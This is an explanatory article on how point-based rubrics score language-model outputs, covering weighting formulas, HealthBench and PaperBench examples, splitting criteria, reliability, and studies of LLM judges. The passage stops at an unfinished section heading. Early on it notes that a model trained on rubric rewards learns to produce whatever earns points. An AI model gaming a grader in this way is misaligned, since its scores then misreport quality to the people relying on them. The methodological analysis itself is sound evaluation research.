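# Granularity, weighting and correlated criteria in point-based rubrics

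## How a point-based rubric turns verdicts into a score

A rubric is a written set of standards for grading work that can be good in many ways, such as an essay, a piece of medical advice or a research report. A point-based rubric is a list in which each entry describes something the work should contain or avoid and carries a number of points. A grader decides whether the work fits each description and adds up the points for the entries that fit. The total, usually expressed as a share of the maximum, is the score.

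The practice comes from education. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework for this kind of grading, and one of its test cases uses 1,240 long-form student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Much of the recent work, though, concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Rubrics make it possible to grade outputs that can't be checked against a multiple-choice answer key or a set of software tests, such as medical advice, a literature review, or the files an agent produces. An agent is a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser and a code editor. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics both for comparing models and for training them, where the model gets a reward for outputs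 that collect more points. A badly built rubric misreports quality, and in training the model also learns to produce whatever earns points.

Some vocabulary is needed. A *criterion* (or *item*) is one statement in a rubric against which someone checks a response. The *judge* is the person or language model that decides whether the response meets the criterion, and each such decision is a *verdict*. A *holistic score* is one overall grade for a whole response, with or without a written description of the levels. An *itemised score* is a total that a fixed formula computes from separate verdicts on the criteria. (The educational literature calls a rubric with separately scored criteria "analytic".)

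The usual complaint about holistic scores is that they are opaque. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) point out in *RubricRAG* that readers can rarely tell from a single number why an answer is good or bad, or which requirement it missed. An itemised score comes with a verdict on each criterion, so readers can see which ones the answer met. Itemising also changes who makes the trade-offs, and when. A holistic judge who sees a brilliant answer with a sloppy layout weighs the two when scoring it. With itemised scoring, whoever wrote the rubric has already made that trade-off by choosing the criteria and their points, probably without having seen the answer.

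### The formula

In the simplest version every criterion *k* has a positive weight $w_k$, the number of points that the rubric states for it (its *nominal weight*), and a verdict $v_k$, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*S* is the points earned divided by the points available, so it runs from 0 to 1. Doubling every weight leaves *S* unchanged, because only the proportions between the weights matter. If all the weights are equal, *S* is the fraction of criteria met. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch also use as a test case, follows this formula, with 931 criteria in total and weights from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding.

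Some rubrics allow verdicts between 0 and 1. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives each of the *n* criteria that apply to a response 100/*n* points. On three of its five dimensions, it then multiplies those points by 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of its seven criteria, partly met three and missed three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. With fourteen criteria, each would have been worth half as much.

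Many rubrics also penalise faults by giving some criteria negative points. For these, $v_k = 1$ means that the fault is present. The sum in the numerator stays the same, but the denominator now counts the positive points only:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a UK government software port of a medical benchmark, gives an example in which a patient with diabetes asks about starting insulin. Four positive criteria carry 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, for a total of 22. Two negative criteria carry −8 (invents clinical information) and −2 (is too technical). The sample response meets all four positive criteria and commits neither fault, so it scores 22/22, or 1. If it had invented clinical information, it would have scored 14/22, or about 0.64. Avoiding a fault earns no points and only prevents a deduction. The denominator must exclude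 the penalties; otherwise this response would score 22/12, well above the intended maximum of 1.

Negative points also allow a score to fall below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving specific dosing for factor replacement. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. If it had also opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. That instruction makes a difference of 20 points because including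 it earns 10 and avoids the 10-point deduction.

The treatment of scores below zero affects published results. The standard procedure for this benchmark leaves individual scores negative and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode from Ravichandran and colleagues and the general formula in *Autorubric* clip each response's score instead. Two responses scoring −0.12 and 0.68 average 0.28 if the negative score stands and 0.34 if it is first raised to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues work for a company that makes a clinical assistant. They report a score of 0.68 for it on the benchmark's hard subset, against 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a figure they took from elsewhere. If they scored their own product as the pseudocode describes, some of that lead may come from the clipping, but it is hard to tell how much without the individual scores.

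### Two rubrics in use

The medical benchmark in these examples is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points but never zero. The criteria are specific to each conversation, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that compares its design with HealthBench's. A language model judges each criterion separately, without seeing the others.

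The benchmark's score is the average of its conversation scores, and every conversation counts equally however many criteria it has. A 5-point criterion moves its conversation's score by 0.5 if 10 positive points are available, but by only 0.1 if 50 are, so points are comparable only within a conversation. Inspect Evals reports that 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication and 4% instruction following. These are shares of the number of criteria, not of the points, so although completeness clearly matters, they do not determine how much of the score depends on each quality.

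Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthBench-Psych* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now report HealthBench scores in the documents that accompany their models. On the 610 conversations about mental health, they found that the five best of 20 models scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close to separate statistically. When scores are that close, fairly modest decisions about how the rubric is built could plausibly change the models' order.

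*ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as "compensatory", meaning that points gained in one place can make up for points lost in another, with no minimum coverage required. Other benchmarks do set a minimum. *ClinConsensus* itself checks 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results on PhysicianBench, which counts a case as solved only if every checkpoint passes.

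*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, applies rubrics to agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference from scratch, without access to the original code. The agent submits a repository with a script, the evaluators run the script on a fresh machine, and a judge grades the repository together with the script's output. The team wrote each paper's rubric with one of that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree. Its root is the claim that the submission has reproduced the paper's core contributions, the next level lists the separate contributions, the level after that lists the parts of each, and so on. The team kept dividing requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge gives a pass or fail verdict only to these final, undivided requirements, called leaves. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total,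 from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest.

Unlike HealthBench's rubrics, these have no penalties, and a weight expresses a requirement's importance only relative to its siblings, the other requirements under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the averaging continues up to the root, which gives the final score. A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path from the root. Suppose the root has two branches with weights 3 and 1. If the heavier branch has five equally weighted leaves, each is worth 3/4 × 1/5 = 0.15 of the final score. If the lighter branch has fifty equally weighted leaves, each is worth 1/4 × 1/50 = 0.005. The lighter branch keeps its quarter of the total no matter how many leaves it has, whereas in a flat list with equal weights its share would depend on the number of leaves. In the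 largest tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves check whether some piece of code ran and only 22 check whether the results match the paper, so matching the results would count for about 1% of the score on a flat list with equal weights.

Each leaf in a PaperBench rubric checks whether the code appears to be correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match. Starace and colleagues observe that a rubric could consist of result leaves alone, since matching the results is what replication means. They added the other two types so that agents get credit for partial progress and scores rise gradually as agents improve. As a result, a submission can earn points for code that never produces the finding. The choice of leaves also affects total scores. OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a lighter variant that requires only the code and grades only the code leaves, although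 these were separate runs on somewhat different tasks.

### The sales report

Real rubrics are too large to work through by hand, so this section and later ones use a small invented one. The task is to write a report explaining why a firm's sales have fallen, and the rubric has four criteria of equal weight. Response A briefly identifies the true cause and gives the figures that show it. Response B is thorough and goes through several explanations in good order, but it settles on one that is not the cause.

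| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names the true cause | 1 | met | not met |
| 2. Supports that cause with figures | 1 | met | not met |
| 3. Considers other explanations | 1 | not met | met |
| 4. Is clearly presented | 1 | met | met |
| **Score** | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Report B may well contain many figures, but they support the wrong cause, so it fails criterion 2 as well as criterion 1. The order of the two scores looks right, but the gap between them may be too small. A firm that acts on report B will fix the wrong problem, and 0.50 is a generous mark for that. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the four verdicts on each report, not the report's purpose.

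Comparing the two scores criterion by criterion shows where A's lead comes from. A gains a quarter of the points on each of criteria 1 and 2 and loses a quarter on criterion 3. Both reports meet criterion 4, so its quarter of the points doesn't affect which one wins. This difference between a criterion's stated weight and its actual influence matters again when setting the weights.

A's lead therefore depends on decisions the rubric's author made before reading either report. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their own rubrics would be equally valid. One decision is how many criteria to write. If the author had split criterion 3 into three equally weighted items, one for each rival explanation that B discusses, B would have scored higher than A. Another is how much the criteria may overlap. No report can meet criterion 2 without also meeting criterion 1, so B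 fails both because of a single mistake about the cause. The last is how much weight to give each criterion. Equal weights are also a choice, and here they make clear presentation count as much as finding the true cause.

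## Choosing between separate criteria and one overall judgment

Teachers and researchers often classify grading as "analytic" or "holistic", but these labels combine three decisions that a rubric's author can make separately. The author decides whether the rubric lists criteria or only describes what work at each level looks like, whether the judge considers the criteria one at a time or all together, and whether a formula or the judge combines the parts into a total.

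Existing benchmarks combine separate criteria and overall judgment in different ways. HealthBench sends the judge a separate request for each criterion on a list, then uses a formula to calculate the score. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. Its judge reads the whole list in one request and answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score is the share of yeses. WildBench, an earlier chat benchmark, also gives the judge a checklist, but only as guidance, and the judge returns a single score from 1 to 10. Examiners who grade essays on a scale may have no list, just a paragraph describing each level.

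| Arrangement | Does the rubric list criteria? | How does the judge read them? | What produces the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | yes | one at a time | formula |
| Prosa | yes | all together | formula |
| WildBench | yes | all together | judge |
| Essay scale | no | as one description per level | judge |

The label "holistic" can mislead readers because papers use it for different arrangements. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), it means a single overall judgment. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), it means a judge that reads the whole rubric at once but still gives a verdict on every criterion, as in Prosa. Readers can infer little about one arrangement from evidence about the other.

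### The case for separate criteria

A narrow question is usually easier to answer than a broad one. A judge can read a sales report and check whether it names the true cause. Choosing between a 6 and a 7 out of 10 for the same report requires weighing accuracy against clarity and thoroughness, and two careful judges can weigh these differently without either making a mistake.

Separate verdicts may also limit the *halo effect*, in which a general impression, or a verdict on one quality, influences the verdicts on the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on supposedly distinct qualities were too closely correlated. In the sales example, report B's polished presentation might persuade a judge that its figures are better than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch designed *Autorubric* to send each criterion to the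 judge in its own request, partly to stop one verdict from influencing the next. This can't remove the halo effect completely, because the judge still reads the whole response each time.

Separate criteria also make disagreement easier to locate. If two judges give a report overall scores of 6 and 8, the scores don't show what they disagree about. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge three research systems on ResearcherBench, the models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth. A rubric's author can use this breakdown to see which criteria to look at again.

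### What a sum leaves out

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the score whatever else the response does, but the value of meeting it often depends on the rest of the response. For example, discussing rival explanations improves a sales report that then settles on the right one, but may just make the mistake more convincing in a report that settles on the wrong one. A judge who gives an overall grade can take this into account. A weighted sum can do so only if the rubric's author anticipated the problem and wrote the condition into a criterion, as criterion 2 of the sales rubric does by asking for figures that support the *true* cause.

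A rubric author can work out how a few criteria interact but can hardly do so for a long list, because four criteria form 6 pairs and thirty form 435. A holistic judge doesn't need anyone to work through the pairs in advance, but nobody can check whether the judge treated the next response the same way.

### Why more items can raise reliability

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from something stable about the responses, as opposed to chance errors in grading. Adding items can raise it for the same reason that averaging several measurements does. Suppose each item reflects the same underlying quality, with reliability $\rho$, and each has its own independent error. When *k* items are added up, the quality part pulls in the same direction every time, so its variance grows with $k^2$. The errors partly cancel, so theirs grows only with *k*. The reliability of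 the total is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{k^2\rho}{k^2\rho + k(1-\rho)} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of a combined score. If a single yes-or-no verdict has a reliability of 0.2, five combined have a reliability of 0.56, ten have 0.71 and twenty have 0.83.

A holistic score carries more information than a single yes-or-no item, so it starts out more reliable. If a holistic score has a reliability of 0.6, a checklist needs six items with a reliability of 0.2 each to match it, and three such items would reach only 0.43. The formula also applies to repeated holistic scores. Averaging two independent ones raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.75, which would take twelve of the weaker items. Adding judges is therefore an alternative to adding items, and a short checklist may be less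 reliable than one good overall grade.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose 20% of the variation in each item reflects quality, 10% reflects the judge's fondness for confident prose, and 70% is chance. The fondness doesn't cancel out because it affects every item in the same way. Agreement between the items will suggest a reliability of 0.3 per item, and the formula will give 0.90 for twenty items. But quality accounts for only 60% of the variation in that total, and adding items cannot raise its share above two-thirds. *Validity*, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, therefore needs a separate check. A twenty-item checklist about layout could be very reliable but useless for finding out why sales fell.

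Language-model judges seem to share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three of them and a classifier with human ratings on seven sets of material graded in levels. On all seven, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For essays by English learners, average agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between judges and humans, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not more with humans.

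### Evidence that itemised scores are more consistent

Prosa tests fairly cleanly what happens when a formula replaces the judge's own weighing of criteria. Three judges from different model families scored the same 16 models, once with overall scores in WildBench's style and once with separate verdicts combined by a formula. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 models with overall scores, but to 14 with the formula. The judge gives all its verdicts in a single request, so asking about one criterion at a time can't explain the gain. The gain was among models ranked close together, since the average rank correlation between judges, which is 1 for identical rankings, was already 0.986 with overall scores and rose to 0.998.

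Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed about 35% of the criteria, and the judges agreed on all 16 ranks. This last result deserves less weight because one of their filters dropped criteria that the lowest-scoring model met and the two highest-scoring models failed, and it relied on the same 16 models and three judges. The filter therefore removed some potential sources of disagreement before they measured agreement. They also leave a comparison with human judgments to future work, so all of these results concern reliability, not validity.

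CheckEval, a method that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, offers similar evidence. It replaces ratings on a scale with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite it for raising agreement. But it changes both the number of questions and the type of answer, so the gain may not come from the splitting. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists do not always improve a model's evaluations. It also finds that even the items it classes as negative often overlap with ones people had written, so an item can seem sensible to its author and still not help.

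Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make grading more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample answers or training for the graders, but that a rubric doesn't make judgments valid by itself. The studies covered quite different tasks and graders, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from separate criteria and how much from the training and examples. Graders can still disagree often when they score criteria separately. In the English learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human raters scored several traits separately, and a rater's level matched the rounded average of the others only 51.4% of the time.

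### RAND's comparison of five methods

The strongest evidence for the overall grade comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a language model to reproduce scores given by experts:

- *Single rubric*: one request contains the original rubric and the response, and the judge returns one score.
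- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric in a more detailed and structured form, and the judge grades with the new version.
- *List-of-items*: the judge checks each element of the rubric in a separate request, and the program adds up the points.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model breaks a descriptive rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation procedure sets their weights.
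- *DSPy prompt optimisation*: a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce grading errors on synthetic examples.

List-of-items and criteria decomposition both produce itemised scores. List-of-items suits technical tasks whose required elements are already well defined. Criteria decomposition is for subjective tasks, where nobody has listed the criteria and a model has to write them. Dev and colleagues treat the two methods as mutually exclusive and never ran both on the same data.

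The study used four datasets. PERSUADE supplied 235 argumentative essays by school students, which experts had graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench supplied 596 responses to harmful requests, each scored from 0 to 3 by adding up three people's yes-or-no judgments. BioTAQ has 48 answers about biology techniques, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has logs of agents trying to order DNA through a company's software, graded from 0 to 6. Doctoral-level biologists graded both biology datasets. Five models served as judges: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

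The table shows the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. On the essays, a distance of 0.12 is roughly 0.6 of a point. Each cell averages the results that Dev and colleagues list for the five judges, with the best and worst judges' results in brackets.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 (0.119–0.136) | 0.119 (0.098–0.146) | 0.168 (0.120–0.263) | 0.058 (0.038–0.105) |
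| Metaprompting | 0.135 (0.125–0.152) | 0.454 (0.436–0.524) | 0.182 (0.129–0.258) | 0.117 (0.045–0.214) |
| List-of-items | not run | not run | 0.146 (0.136–0.155) | 0.092 (0.076–0.131) |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 (0.136–0.180) | 0.257 (0.196–0.387) | not run | not run |
| DSPy | 0.258 (0.137–0.333) | 0.205 (0.116–0.469) | 0.215 (0.122–0.283) | 0.190 (0.188–0.198) |

The single rubric has the lowest average error on three of the four datasets, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the judges with weaker baseline models that also used the single-rubric prompt, so it shows only that better models grade better. The evidence against itemising comes from the differences in the table.

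Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with every judge on both datasets where the team tried it. The gap was large on HarmBench, where GPT-4.1's error was 0.235 with decomposition and 0.098 without, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for any of the five judges. The gap was smaller on the essays, and close to zero for GPT-4.1 (0.136 against 0.134). The intervals on the essays are clearly separate for three judges and overlap for the other two.

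List-of-items had mixed results. On TwistDNA, all five judges had a higher error with it. On BioTAQ, its average error was lower, mostly because Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Without Haiku, both methods average about 0.144. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric, and their mini versions did slightly better with separate items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one request, which fits these results, although the confidence intervals are wide with only 48 answers. They also found that the error of list-of-items fell as the lists got longer, but they had only one question at each of the longest lengths.

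### How far the RAND result carries

The expert scores on the essays favour an overall grade, because the graders filled in an analytical rating form but then gave a single holistic score, which the judges had to reproduce. On the scoring scale, an essay belongs at 3 if it shows "one or more" of several weaknesses, so one serious weakness can hold it down whatever its other strengths. Criteria decomposition adds up weighted parts and can only approximate such a rule, while the single-rubric judge can apply it directly. HarmBench's human labels are also overall judgments, about whether a response carries out the harmful request, so the study tried decomposition only where people had given overall verdicts. On BioTAQ, where the rubric gives one point per item, itemising did about as well as the single rubric or better.

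The weights are another weak point. The optimisation procedure set them using 85 synthetic samples. GPT-4.1 wrote each response to fit a target score, and the team kept it only if another model gave it the same score. With the tree structure that the team used for the essays, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones. The error rose from 0.109 to 0.167 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.110 to 0.180 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues think the method overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the synthetic data that real essays don't share. The synthetic essays may also have been easier to grade. The experiment tested a model's decomposition with weights fitted to artificial data, rather than a list of criteria that an expert wrote and weighted.

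The judges were also older models, four of the five came from one company, and the team left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Newer judges might move the result in either direction. A stronger judge might handle a complex overall judgment better, which would favour the single rubric, but it might also make fewer mistakes on the separate verdicts, which would favour itemising.

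The most secure result seems fairly narrow. If experts have already written a good descriptive scale and the goal is to reproduce their overall scores, having a model break the scale into weighted parts is likely to reduce agreement with those scores.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

RAND's single rubric differs from its itemising methods both in how the judge reads the criteria and in what produces the total, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a comparison in September 2026 that avoids this problem. Their judges gave one verdict per criterion in both conditions, and the only planned change was whether the judge read one criterion or the whole rubric. The three judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all much newer than RAND's. Each gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 responses, which included chemistry answers,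 medical chats, learner essays and dialogues, and the team compared these verdicts with human ones.

Accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the judges read the whole rubric. Across nine sets of material and three judges, reading the whole rubric gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 27 comparisons, lower accuracy in 11 and equal accuracy in 3. Only four of the differences were statistically clear, two of them gains and two losses. On the learner essays, reading the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 on general assistant replies. Over all nine sets, Luna gained 1.5 points, Gemini 1.4 and DeepSeek 0.3, but without the essays, Luna and Gemini had small losses that could be due to chance.

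Individual verdicts changed more than these averages suggest. Luna gave the same verdict in both conditions 75.7% of the time, Gemini 88.4% and DeepSeek 77.4%. Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' own inconsistency. When the team repeated identical whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the responses, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed, as did 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's. On those responses, verdicts matched less often across the two conditions than between the identical runs, by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. So the way of asking affects verdicts, but about as many get better as get worse. The two conditions ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of the difference.

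Luna's results on the essays may show a slight halo effect. When it graded all the traits together, its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion but rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary. If the verdicts on an essay become more alike, a judge could well become less accurate on the trait it had graded best and more accurate on those it had graded badly. But accuracy figures alone can't confirm this, and a judge that had only become less harsh might show much the same pattern.

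Huynh and colleagues also compared separate requests with a single batch, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the judge and the human graders put pairs of essays in the same order. They reported results on five traits for one set of argumentative essays. With separate requests, GPT-4o agreed slightly better with the humans on four traits, such as organisation (0.497 against 0.448), and slightly worse on the mechanics of writing (0.362 against 0.388). Llama also did better on four of the five. On the same essays, trait scores did not clearly agree better with the humans than overall grades did. GPT-4o's agreement on the overall grade was 0.437, within the range for its trait scores, while Llama's was 0.576, higher than for any of its trait scores. This comparison is rough because overall grades and trait scores are measured against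 different human scores.

Judging the whole rubric in a single request is cheaper than sending a request for each criterion. In the September comparison, it cut the cost by 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. Costs fell by less than the number of requests, which dropped from 5,003 to 1,021, because the judge still has to reason about every criterion and explain every verdict. These rubrics were short, with about two criteria per response for the medical chats and ten for the longest dialogues. The result may not carry over to rubrics with thirty or more criteria, where a judge has more chances to skip or mix up items.

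### When each choice is more reliable

Judging each criterion separately and combining the verdicts with a formula is probably more reliable than one overall judgment when someone who knows the task can state requirements that a judge can check one by one, and when there are enough requirements for chance errors to cancel out. BioTAQ's biology answers come close to meeting these conditions. The advantage is greatest when different judges must produce the same ranking, as in Prosa, or when the judge is a small model.

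An overall grade works better when quality depends on how the parts fit together, particularly when the aim is to match experts who give overall grades. It also makes sense when the rubric's author can think of only three or four criteria, because so few may be less reliable than one good overall score. An overall grade needs a capable judge and a clear description of each level. If a single grade is too erratic, averaging two judges' grades may help more than inventing criteria, provided the judges don't make the same mistakes.

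With a short rubric and a current model, grading all the criteria in one request costs less than grading them separately and, on the September evidence, is about as accurate. Separate requests are worth the extra cost for small models and perhaps for long lists of criteria. The effect varied with the kind of material even for the same judge, so a rubric's author would benefit from grading a sample both ways and comparing the results with human verdicts before choosing.

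## Deciding how finely to split the criteria

An author who chooses separate criteria must then decide how small to make them. This takes four steps: check whether each criterion measures only one thing, split any that don't, decide how many points each part gets, and stop before the parts become trivial. Advice to rubric authors mostly covers the first two steps. The third is easier to overlook, although it can change which response scores highest.

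### Testing whether a criterion is atomic

A criterion is *atomic* if it tests only one thing, so a judge can mark it met or unmet without weighing parts against each other. Rubric writers can check this by asking whether a response could do half of what the criterion asks and leave the judge to decide whether half is enough. If so, the criterion isn't atomic. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, gives the example of a criterion that asks a response to identify the god of war as Ares and to state that he is the son of Zeus and Hera. A response can get the name right and the parents wrong, so the paper splits the criterion in two.

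The word "and" can signal that a criterion contains several requirements, but vague wording can hide them without it. In the sales rubric, "is clearly presented" could refer to plain language, a sensible order or readable tables. Sometimes rewording works better than splitting. Patel and colleagues replace a criterion about clear, readable formatting with "Uses a bullet-point list", which leaves the judge much less to decide. They also state the expected answer in the criterion, such as a length of 12 metres, instead of only requiring the length.

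Splitting requirements can do harm when they are worth little unless a response meets them together. One GIM problem is a variant of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. A single criterion covers the whole plan of three crossings, which makes sense because one wrong crossing ruins the plan. Another problem asks for the five turns that lead through a maze, which are right, left, right, right, right. Its rubric has a criterion for each turn and a sixth for using a numbered list. A numbered list that said "turn right" five times would meet five of the six criteria and score 0.83 from a fully confident judge, despite going wrong at the second junction. Four leading models averaged 0.34 on this problem. Separate criteria for the turns help a developer see where a model went wrong, but their sum is a poor measure of whether it solved the maze.

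### What a split does to the score

Criterion 3 of the sales rubric, "considers other explanations", isn't atomic because it doesn't specify how many explanations or which ones. Suppose the author replaces it with four items: "considers a price rise", "considers a new competitor", "considers a seasonal dip" and "compares these explanations with one another". Each item is worth one point, like every other criterion in the rubric. Report B meets all four and report A meets none.

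The rubric now has seven points. A still has its three points, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43. B has one point for presentation and four for the new items, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. B, which blames the wrong cause, now scores well above A, though neither report has changed.

| Parts of criterion 3, one point each | Report A | Report B | Share of points for criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not split) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 25% |
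| 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 40% |
| 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 57% |

With criterion 3 split into *k* parts, A scores 3/(3 + *k*) and B scores (1 + *k*)/(3 + *k*). The denominators are equal, so the report with more points ranks higher. A leads by two points on the other criteria, and B gains one point for each part of criterion 3, so they tie at *k* = 2. In general, if one response leads by *D* points on the other criteria, and only its rival meets the *k* parts, worth *w* points each, the rival moves ahead once *kw* exceeds *D*.

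The general effect on the weights follows from counting points. Let *W* be the total number of positive points and *w* the points for the criterion that the author splits. Its share before the split is *w*/*W*. If each of the *k* parts receives the full *w* points, together they carry *kw*. The total loses the original *w* and gains *kw*, so it becomes *W* + (*k* − 1)*w*. The new share is

$$\frac{k\,w}{W+(k-1)\,w}$$

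If a criterion worth 5% of the points is split into parts that each keep its full point value, the parts together carry 21% of the points when there are five of them and 50% when there are nineteen. Every other criterion's share falls, although nobody has decided that those criteria matter less. Each of their shares is multiplied by *W*/(*W* + (*k* − 1)*w*), where *W* is the original point total, *w* is the split criterion's original point value and *k* is the number of parts.

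This formula has the same form as the Spearman–Brown formula for reliability, with the criterion's original share in place of the reliability of one item. Extra items can therefore both measure a quality more reliably and give it more weight. An author who wants only the added reliability has to offset the added weight.

Splitting a penalty can be even harsher in scoring like HealthBench's, where negative points don't enter the denominator, because each extra deduction counts in full. The insulin rubric had 22 positive points and a deduction of 8 for inventing clinical information. If the author split that fault into an invented dose, an invented test result and an invented medical history, at −8 each, a response with all three would lose 24 points instead of 8, which is more than the positive criteria can earn.

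### Keeping the original weight

The simplest remedy is to divide the original weight among the parts. If each of the four new items in the sales rubric is worth a quarter of a point, A scores 3/4 and B scores (1 + 4 × 1/4)/4 = 2/4, as before. An author who prefers whole numbers can multiply every weight by four. The three unsplit criteria are then worth 4 points each and the new items 1 point each, so A scores 12/16 and B scores 8/16.

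This keeps the criterion's maximum influence fixed, but individual scores can still change. Suppose a third report names the true cause, supports it with figures, is clearly presented and mentions one rival explanation in passing. Under the original wording, a generous judge would give it full marks and a strict one 0.75. After the split it scores 3.25/4, or 0.81. That partial credit is a good reason to split the criterion. The parts don't have to be equal, and comparing the explanations is arguably worth more than mentioning any one of them. If the rubric's author decides that rival explanations deserve more than a quarter of the total, they can deliberately increase the weight of the whole group.

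A weighted tree like PaperBench's does the division automatically. The author keeps "considers other explanations" as a parent with a quarter of the score and puts the four items under it, so each item gets 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6% of the score. Adding a fifth item would reduce each share to 5% without changing the weight of finding the true cause.

The protection depends on where the author puts the new parts. Suppose one of the four items needs splitting into three. If the three parts go *under* that item, they share its 6%. If they replace it *beside* the other three items, the parent has six children of equal weight, and the three parts together carry half of the parent's share instead of a quarter. Weights outside the parent don't change, but the same drift has happened among its children.

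Without a tree or explicit weights, a rubric author cannot easily make this correction. GIM averages a problem's criteria equally, apart from an adjustment for the judge's confidence, and none of Patel and colleagues' nine rules for writing rubrics concerns weights. An author who follows the rule on atomic criteria and splits the Ares criterion in two also doubles the points available for Ares.

### Why people give more weight to detail

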